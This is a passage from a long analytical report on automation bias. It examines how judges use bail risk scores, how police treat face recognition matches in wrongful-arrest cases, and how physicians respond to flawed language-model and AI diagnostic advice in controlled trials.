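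Nobody recorded what judges were thinking, and the court data don't show what they discussed on the calls. Albright's evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said they released people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal when a killing followed a low bail that went against the risk assessment. In her paper, Albright describes the results as "consistent with" reduced liability. In the interview with McKay, she goes further than the data support by saying that the recommendation "changed judges' incentives".

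This recommendation came from a statute, so a judge who followed it could point to the legislature, which had chosen the cut-off in public. The twelve questions alone would probably have given her less protection. Kentucky's law is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a hospital's or a bank's software gives the person using it.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change in the opposite direction. Its officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants, using a tool that could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed detention recommendations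 only slightly less often than before.

The size of the drop fits what happened in Kentucky, but it can't show that recommendations matter apart from predictions, because ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, as Albright points out. Officers may have released fewer people because they no longer had a recommendation to back them, or because the new version made different predictions about those people. Kentucky is the better test because its scores did not change.

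Officers also faced pressures beyond the software change. At ICE's New York office, releases fell from about 16% of cases before June 2017 to under 2% afterwards, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). Releases overall fell by half, so the tool alone is unlikely to explain the steeper drop in New York.

Hausman reports one thing that Albright had to infer. After the tool stopped recommending release, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released somebody anyway. Being overruled is a real drawback for an officer. The supervisors could also have been reacting to the new predictions, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it is the closest any of these field studies comes to observing a penalty for going against a recommendation.

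### How weak the influence can be

Other studies of courts, including one of the same Kentucky law, give a much less dramatic picture. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases. According to the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), she found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime went up. Racial disparities in detention did not change once she allowed for regional trends. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

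Her findings mostly fit Albright's. Her 13 points are close to Albright's 15, and Albright's data stop in mid-2013, before most of the fading could appear. A change in money bail also may not free many people, because some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway.

The fading is harder to reconcile with the blame explanation. If the recommendation protected judges, the protection should have lasted as long as the law did. Perhaps judges discovered that it protected them less than they had hoped. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant, who was out on release, for a violent crime. Albright reads this as support for her theory, because public attention makes lenient mistakes more damaging to judges. But the finding also suggests that following a recommendation doesn't make judges feel very safe.

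In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss found that Pennsylvania judges ignored a tool for predicting reoffending, for reasons other than distrust of algorithms. Counties had their own practices for pre-sentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had changed the tool after years of resistance, and the information was poorly communicated to judges.

The strongest evidence of weak influence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that more than 40 counties use. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes it as the first field trial of its kind. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting that a defendant would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly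 from those of judges without it.

The 70% figure is a poor measure of influence. A judge who never sees a recommendation will still agree with it in many cases, because she is looking at much the same criminal record. The recommendation's influence is how much more often judges agree with it once they have seen it.

In a related analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone produced more errors than judges deciding alone, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail too often. Judges who simply adopted its recommendations should have made more errors, but these judges didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale deference.

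The trial could still have missed smaller effects. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, so if the two groups were roughly equal in size, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Recommendations could change a fair number of decisions without shifting the overall error rate by more than that, particularly if they improved some decisions and worsened others.

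### Which overrides help

A judge who often departs from the tool's recommendations may be correcting its mistakes or adding her own. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, reports "tremendous variation" among judges in how closely they follow recommendations, so averages across judges can hide both the corrections and the added mistakes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' decisions with a tool's recommendations, using the court's random assignment of cases to judges. Some of the 62 judges did better than the tool. To see why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, that the tool didn't use. The better judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were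 more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

So both groups used information the tool lacked, but only one used it well. With only 62 judges, the finding is suggestive, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say.

Since 2003, a tool in Virginia has recommended alternatives to prison for some low-risk offenders at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often overrode it, and that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when they would. Age, marriage and employment were associated with lighter sentences than the tool implied, while black offenders received longer ones.

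Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that bias against another group may explain this. If so, it would resemble selective adherence in a real-world setting, with judges more willing to grant mercy to some people than to others. But judges saw information that the researchers' data didn't contain, and some of it may differ by race, so the pattern alone can't prove why they decided as they did. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted.

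### When judges mention the score

The court data don't show what judges say when they follow or reject a score. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Judges opened many of the hearings with the same announcement: "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." They cited a score when it supported a politically useful decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave a brief reason of their own.

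A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall said that when a victim wants the defendant locked up and he intends to set a bond, he sometimes tells the victim that the court is "guided by a risk assessment". He called this using the score "as a justification". Hall was describing in himself a motive that Albright could only infer. He works in a different court with a different tool, and one unusually frank judge can't establish what judges had in mind in about 131,000 Kentucky cases. Still, his account makes the blame explanation much easier to believe.

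Judges needed the tool's protection less when they were strict because, as Esthappan notes, a judge faces no political consequences for being harsher than the score. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score, and order detention because the man had used a high-capacity magazine. Both overrides may have been right, since the tool didn't account for weapons and an old record can be a poor guide to how a man of 62 will behave. But the score didn't decide either case, and if Garcia had followed the low score and released the second man, she would have had a much harder time explaining her decision to the newspapers.

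Time pressure produced something closer to automation bias. Judge Brown said that he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it, but that he goes straight to the number when he has run into court without reading the file.

These ways of using a score are hard to tell apart from the record. The phrase "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment" could describe a judge who changed her mind because of the score, one who would have decided the same way without it, or one who wanted something to tell the victim. The score comes to be seen as an independent reason in all three cases, but it affected the decision only in the first.

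### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They think this should reassure lawyers who worry about automation bias. Their review doesn't cover Stevenson's study of Kentucky or the studies by Albright, Hausman and Esthappan, and they say their search was not exhaustive.

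The first half of the conclusion holds up surprisingly well against Albright's results. After the law took effect, judges released somewhat under half of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so they went against the recommendation more often than they followed it. Near the upper cut-off, they rejected it in about seven cases out of ten.

Albright does not show that the extra releases were mistakes. Over-reliance means following advice despite having good reason to reject it, and she measured only how much decisions changed. Stevenson did find more missed court dates and pretrial crime, but any policy of jailing fewer people is likely to bring some of that.

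"At most modest" is harder to defend, because a rise of 15 percentage points from a base of 31% is large for a recommendation that a judge could set aside with two words, even if a small part of the rise came from judges hearing risk levels for the first time. The effect may have faded later, but thousands of people had their bail set in the meantime.

The reassurance about automation bias also doesn't cover a judge who distrusts a tool and reads the whole file, but still follows the recommendation because doing so is safer if she is later blamed for the outcome. Training her to spot the tool's errors wouldn't change her decision, since she was never fooled. Changing who gets blamed would, and whoever writes the recommendation has some control over that. In Kentucky, the recommendation came from an elected legislature that wanted fewer people in jail, while in immigration detention it came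 from the agency doing the detaining.

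## Face recognition matches that police treated as identifications

Kentucky's bail judges at least knew that the risk level came from a pretrial officer with a questionnaire. A detective who receives a name from a face recognition search may not know who ran the search or how, and the judge who signs the arrest warrant may not know about the search at all. By then, police may be saying that they have identified the suspect, when the search produced only a list of similar faces.

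### What a face search returns

A search starts with a picture of the unknown person, called a probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of known faces, such as mugshots or driver's license photos, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image.

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and measures how close two lists are (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). The system Carragher and Hancock worked with gives each pair of faces a score between −1 and +1 and treats 0.40 or more as the same person. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

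Other systems show a score out of 100, which depends only on the two photos being compared. The chance that both photos show the same person also depends on how many people the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. People can easily misread a score of 98 as a 98% chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stranger in a million looks enough like the culprit to score 98 or more. A database of 10 million people will contain about ten such strangers. If the culprit is also in the database and scores at least 98, a name picked at random from those eleven has a 9% chance of being his. If he isn't in the database, the chance is zero. A database of 1,000 people would almost certainly contain no such stranger, so a score of 98 there would be much stronger evidence of a correct match.

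### How Kimberlee Williams became a suspect

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail over the withdrawals. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), have traced how police got her name. The ACLU represents Williams, so this is her side's account.

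A bank investigator emailed an image from the security footage to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photo. The investigator then told Montgomery County police that Williams had been identified "using facial recognition software", but didn't say who had run the search or how. From that message, the detectives couldn't tell which database the software had searched, how high Williams had scored or who else it had returned.

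The investigator told police in the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the Montgomery County investigation. The word "recognized" suggests that someone who knew Williams had seen the picture. The Montgomery County investigation also looked like a separate reason to suspect her, although it was based on the same search.

The detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike, which they probably did. Software that searches for similar faces will usually return one even when it has the wrong person, so the comparison showed little more than that the software had found a similar face.

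Nobody checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, though she had social media posts tagged with Oklahoma locations. One of the frauds involved a check made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, and the detectives didn't look into that name either. According to Yu and Wessler, police then concealed the face recognition search from the court when they applied for a warrant, so the court had no reason to ask how reliable the search was.

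In June 2021, Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards checked her identification and found the warrants. She was in jail until mid-December, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, and lost her job. A bank investigator and detectives in three counties had all named her as a suspect, but they all relied on one search by an unnamed member of a mailing list.

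### A lineup built around a lookalike

Police policies often warn that a match alone is not grounds for an arrest. Some detectives therefore put the matched person in a photo lineup, where a witness tries to pick out the culprit from photos of that person and several fillers, people police know to be innocent.

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest that followed such a lineup. The ACLU, which represents him, sets out his case in the press release *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup, and police got a warrant.

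Dillon's lawsuit alleges that the police withheld several facts from the court. A McDonald's employee had called the culprit a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of license plate readers had also found no record of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The Maryland detectives never looked for evidence that would have cleared Williams. If Dillon's allegations are right, the Florida police had such evidence and made the arrest anyway. The arrest came eight months after the match, according to *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026), so they would have had time to consider the evidence. The lineup may have made that evidence easier to dismiss, because it looked like a second identification by someone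 who had been at the scene.

In an ordinary case, police suspect somebody for a reason unrelated to his looks, perhaps because he used a stolen card. If he is innocent, there is no reason to expect him to resemble the culprit more than the fillers in the lineup do, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence. After a face search, the suspect is in the lineup because he resembles the culprit, and the witness may only be noticing the same resemblance.

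Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. To find how much a pick should change the odds of guilt, we divide the chance that the witness would pick the suspect if he were guilty by the chance that the witness would pick him if he were innocent. We then multiply the odds by the result.

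| Suspect in the lineup | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Odds multiply by | A 20% chance of guilt becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary suspect | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Suspect found by a face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

A detective who trusts the second kind of pick as much as the first will think the suspect is probably guilty, when the chance is only about one in four.

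Better lineup fillers would help. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken picks away from him, and that this protection disappears when he stands out. The Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with 'Unfair' Lineups* reports that unfair lineups also make witnesses worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. After a face search, the fillers would have to resemble the culprit about as closely as the suspect does. Such fillers are hard to find when the software may have picked the suspect out of millions of photos, and it would often be easier to check whether he was in town when the crime happened.

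Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after a lineup of this kind. Many people wrongly arrested after a false match looked different from the culprit. Michael Oliver, in Detroit, had full tattoo sleeves that the person in the image did not have, and Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the culprit.

### What people do with a suggested match

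*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether being shown a prior decision changes how people judge two faces. The researchers gave 376 volunteers twelve pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", a decision that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Others saw no labels. By design, the labels were right half the time.

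Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 19% of the time when they saw no label, 25% when the label read "same", and 17% when it read "different". Labels from a computer and from a human swayed them equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%).

A "same" label lowered how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces a match. They told faces apart about as well with labels as without them, so Howard and colleagues don't think the labels distracted them from the photos. The lower threshold could explain how the Maryland detectives looked at the photos and still agreed with the search.

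Carragher and Hancock used far more accurate labels. Their participants first judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with a simulated system's answer on the screen. In most of the experiments, participants knew exactly how accurate the system was, and they were instructed to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

| Experiment | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
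|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Howard and colleagues, computer labels | 50% | 75% | 73% |
| Carragher and Hancock, very accurate system | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accurate system | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Carragher and Hancock, poor system | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, system wrong only on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |

*Share of face pairs judged correctly. In the first row, the people alone are a separate group of volunteers.*

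An accurate system made people better at the task, but they did worse than they would have by copying its answers. With the most accurate system, they made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system alone made 2. Most of the extra errors came from overruling the system's correct answers.

Participants also missed many of the system's mistakes. When the most accurate system wrongly matched two strangers, participants' accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, though there were only two such pairs. In the last experiment, the system erred only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch these errors and beat the system, but accuracy on those pairs fell too.

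The poor system did no measurable harm. This was also true when participants knew only that it would be right on "most" trials, so they seem to have noticed that it wasn't much good.

The table does not show that police should accept whatever the software returns. Half the pairs in Carragher and Hancock's test were true matches, and the photos were fairly clear. The real system behind their simulation made no errors on this test, so they had to choose which pairs to mislabel. In a police search, the probe photo may be blurry and the culprit may not be in the database.

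An earlier experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues, which Carragher and Hancock describe, was closer to police work. A commercial system searched a database of millions and returned the eight faces most similar to each probe photo. Participants found the right person in only 45% of the lists that included him. When he wasn't on the list, they correctly rejected all eight faces 45% of the time and picked the wrong person the other 55%. Passport officers who used such software at work also made errors on more than half the lists.

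Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether other information on the examiner's screen affects how faces are compared. Their 149 participants compared a real surveillance image with three candidate faces. In one task, the experimenters randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face labeled 98 as more similar to the culprit (4.21 on a seven-point scale) than the faces labeled 90 (3.58) and 84 (3.20).

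But the scores had no effect on whom they picked. Among those who chose somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. Stewart and Kukucka write that automation bias impeded attempts to identify the culprit, which is more than this result supports. The result doesn't show that scores are harmless either. All three scores were high and every group saw them, so the experiment couldn't test whether seeing scores made people readier to pick somebody.

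The other task gave each candidate a detail about his life, again at random. Of the participants who made a choice, 51.2% picked the candidate with previous convictions for similar crimes, 22.6% picked the one who had served in the Coast Guard, and 26.2% picked the one who was already in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that this last candidate had been in prison but missed that he was there at the time of the crime. That is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read.

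Every candidate in both tasks was presumably innocent, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people recognize the right man. The participants were members of the public. The two tasks are also hard to compare, because the scores task used only white faces and the other used only black faces. Still, the result about convictions closely fits the Williams case, where detectives in two counties read that she was already a suspect elsewhere before they compared the photos.

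Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and biographical details from examiners, shuffling the candidates, and having a second examiner check the result without knowing the first one's answer. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. An examiner who picks one of these faces has certainly made a mistake. In an ordinary search, nobody can tell at the time whether a pick is wrong.

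A warning not to rely on the match is probably less effective. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants followed a system's labels even after experimenters told them to ignore the labels. Poor images may increase this reliance. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a study by Barragan and colleagues in which labels influenced participants more when the faces were partly covered.

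### Why the known arrests don't give an error rate

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match. When the ACLU sued Detroit's police over one of these arrests in 2021, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake. The 15 known cases can't show whether they were right, because calculating an error rate requires the total number of wrongful arrests and the number of cases they came from, and we know neither.

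The numerator should include every wrongful arrest, but a case becomes public only if somebody discovers both the mistake and the face recognition search behind it. Williams could prove where she had been. A person without such proof might plead guilty, and if the warrant doesn't mention face recognition, the defense lawyer may never learn that police used it. Even a determined count like Yu and Wessler's misses cases, such as that of Alain Osorio, who was arrested in 2024 after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, matched him to a check fraud. He later showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the check.

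The rate of wrongful arrests should be calculated as a share of all searches, or of all arrests that followed a search. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Dividing the 15 known wrongful arrests by 60,000 gives 0.025%, but that figure is meaningless because most of those arrests followed searches for state and local police.

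Most of the people on the list are black, and Yu and Wessler point to studies in which the software produced more false matches for people of color. That may well be part of the reason, but we can't separate it, using the list alone, from differences in whom police search for and how carefully they check. The list also doesn't show that police would do better without the software. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 70% of the more than 375 wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has exposed in the United States.

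### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

American police departments generally treat a match as a lead, at least in their written policies. ICE, the immigration agency, reportedly gives matches much more weight. Its agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and look up their immigration status.

In October 2025, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told it that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, "including a birth certificate", if the app identifies the person as an alien. Common Dreams published his statement, which he had given to the news site 404 Media.

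Thompson's account of what officials said conflicts with the Department of Homeland Security's written rules. In a letter with the ACLU and other organizations, the privacy group EPIC (2025) quoted a 2023 department directive that bars using face recognition as the "sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". The groups asked the department to confirm whether the directive was still in force. They also pointed out that Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

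404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that agents in Oregon scanned a detained woman's face with Mobile Fortify and got two different names, both wrong, according to testimony from a Customs and Border Protection official. One case doesn't show how often this happens. But even an officer who knew nothing about the woman could see that at least one of the names was wrong, so it is hard to justify calling either of them definitive.

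If Thompson's account is accurate, the policy is worse than ordinary automation bias because it lets officers disregard a birth certificate. A birth certificate is a useful check on a face match, since its errors don't depend on how someone's face looks in a photo. Under the policy, an officer could detain a citizen who is holding proof of citizenship without breaking any rules.

In January 2026, Thompson introduced a bill to ban such apps outside ports of entry (Biometric Update, *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*). Meanwhile, the use of face recognition in immigration enforcement has been spreading. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that verifies immigration status. Some local police already had access to an ICE app that month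 (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). In September, the opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) described Mobile Fortify as integral to that year's enforcement campaign in Minnesota, in which the city of Minneapolis estimated 4,000 arrests.

### What police need besides a match

Courts and legislatures have started to ask for more than a match. Osorio sued the detective in his case, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to think the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled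 on Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

In a similar pending case, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing police in North Dakota. She claims that they treated a face recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

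The Kentucky ruling doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. The police in Dillon's case could claim they had it, because a witness had picked him from a lineup. Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, under the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested in January 2020. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has a similar protection in state law, and that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using face recognition altogether.

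The Detroit rule is a good one because two pieces of evidence can amount to little more than one. If Florida had had the same rule, the police would have needed other evidence against Dillon, and the most obvious sources, such as the license plate readers, pointed away from him.

But officers can follow such a rule only if they know that the lead came from face recognition. In two of the three Maryland counties, the bank's message said only that the suspect had been "recognized". A careful detective there could have read and agreed with the Detroit rule without realizing that it applied to Kimberlee Williams's case.

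## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A doctor who consults ChatGPT about a patient knows that the advice comes from a machine, whereas some of the Maryland detectives did not know this about the tip that named Kimberlee Williams. The doctor may also have taken a course on how such systems go wrong. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how well doctors with such training cope with wrong answers.

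### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Every case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore, and they could also use their normal reference sources.

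Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, then graded its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

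These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of almost 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

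Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show how much the training helped.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The gap between the groups' scores measures more than automation bias. A physician who spots a planted error and ignores the recommendation still has to make the diagnosis alone. She will probably score lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer, even though she did not defer to the model. The paper nevertheless concludes that the errors lowered performance "by inducing automation bias", and the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias".

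The 14 points therefore combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the two. It would also have shown whether doctors are better off with advice that is wrong half the time or with none.

The nearest substitute for a group without advice is an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. It randomised 60 physicians, also with AI training, to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. If doctors in the later trial would also have scored around 43% on their own, they did much better with flawed advice than they would have with none, and the whole gap between them and the doctors given sound advice could reflect less help from the model rather than harm from its errors.

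That assumption is doubtful, because doctors with ordinary access to a language model scored 71.4% in the first trial, while doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% in the second. The cases, the doctors or the way they got the advice must have differed. Doctors elsewhere also seem to have less to gain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Doctors who can score 74% alone could easily score lower with advice that is wrong half the time.

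An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives clearer evidence that doctors follow wrong advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and were given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

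This comparison is also with correct advice, but the loss of correct advice is a much less likely explanation here. For that to explain the result, the inexperienced radiologists would have to misrate four out of five mammograms when working alone.

### Answering first and seeing the advice afterwards

The most direct way to tell whether advice changed a doctor's mind is to record the doctor's answer before showing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

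The advice came from CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds, and cites the passages it used. The physicians first answered a question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations and marked whether each cited passage supported that answer. Finally, they could keep their own answer or change it.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA's.

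Chanda and colleagues then measured how well the physicians distinguished good advice from bad, using two rates:

share of correct advice adopted = wrong first answers changed to CORA's correct one ÷ all wrong first answers where CORA was correct

share of incorrect advice resisted = right first answers kept when CORA was wrong ÷ all right first answers where CORA was wrong

The adoption and resistance rates count only cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. Someone who always followed CORA would adopt all of its correct advice and resist none of its incorrect advice, while someone who always ignored it would do the opposite. The physicians adopted 110 of 171 correct answers (64.3%) and resisted 31 of 48 incorrect ones (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues rightly see this as evidence against indiscriminate deference.

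In 17 of the 48 cases, a physician gave up a right answer after CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up 23 right answers in all, so the other six must have been changed even though CORA agreed with them.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Neither average shows the large difference between cases where a physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer and cases where she thought none did.

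| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct advice adopted | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Incorrect advice resisted | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians nearly always kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

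The percentages are based on only 25 and 23 physicians, so one physician deciding differently would move either by about four points. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already begun to doubt her first answer may have read the passage more generously, so her rating could partly be a result of changing her mind. The instructions told physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was correct, but they may not have been able to. Chanda and colleagues call these estimates "imprecise and observational" and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation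 separately.

The paper also cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. Those participants weren't experts and only reported their trust, but the result makes it more plausible that the citations themselves had some effect on the physicians.

CORA wrote its answer from the same passages it cited, so the citation was not a second source that agreed with the model, though readers may take it for one. If the search returns a passage about the right disease that doesn't answer the question, the answer and the citation can both be wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none because it "manufactures an appearance of verifiability".

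The physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

### Why harm was rare in lung pathology

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial with far fewer harmful results. Their system analyses images of tissue and is not a language model, but doctors can follow its wrong answers in the same way. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model's prediction on screen and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half of them had the model's help first. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

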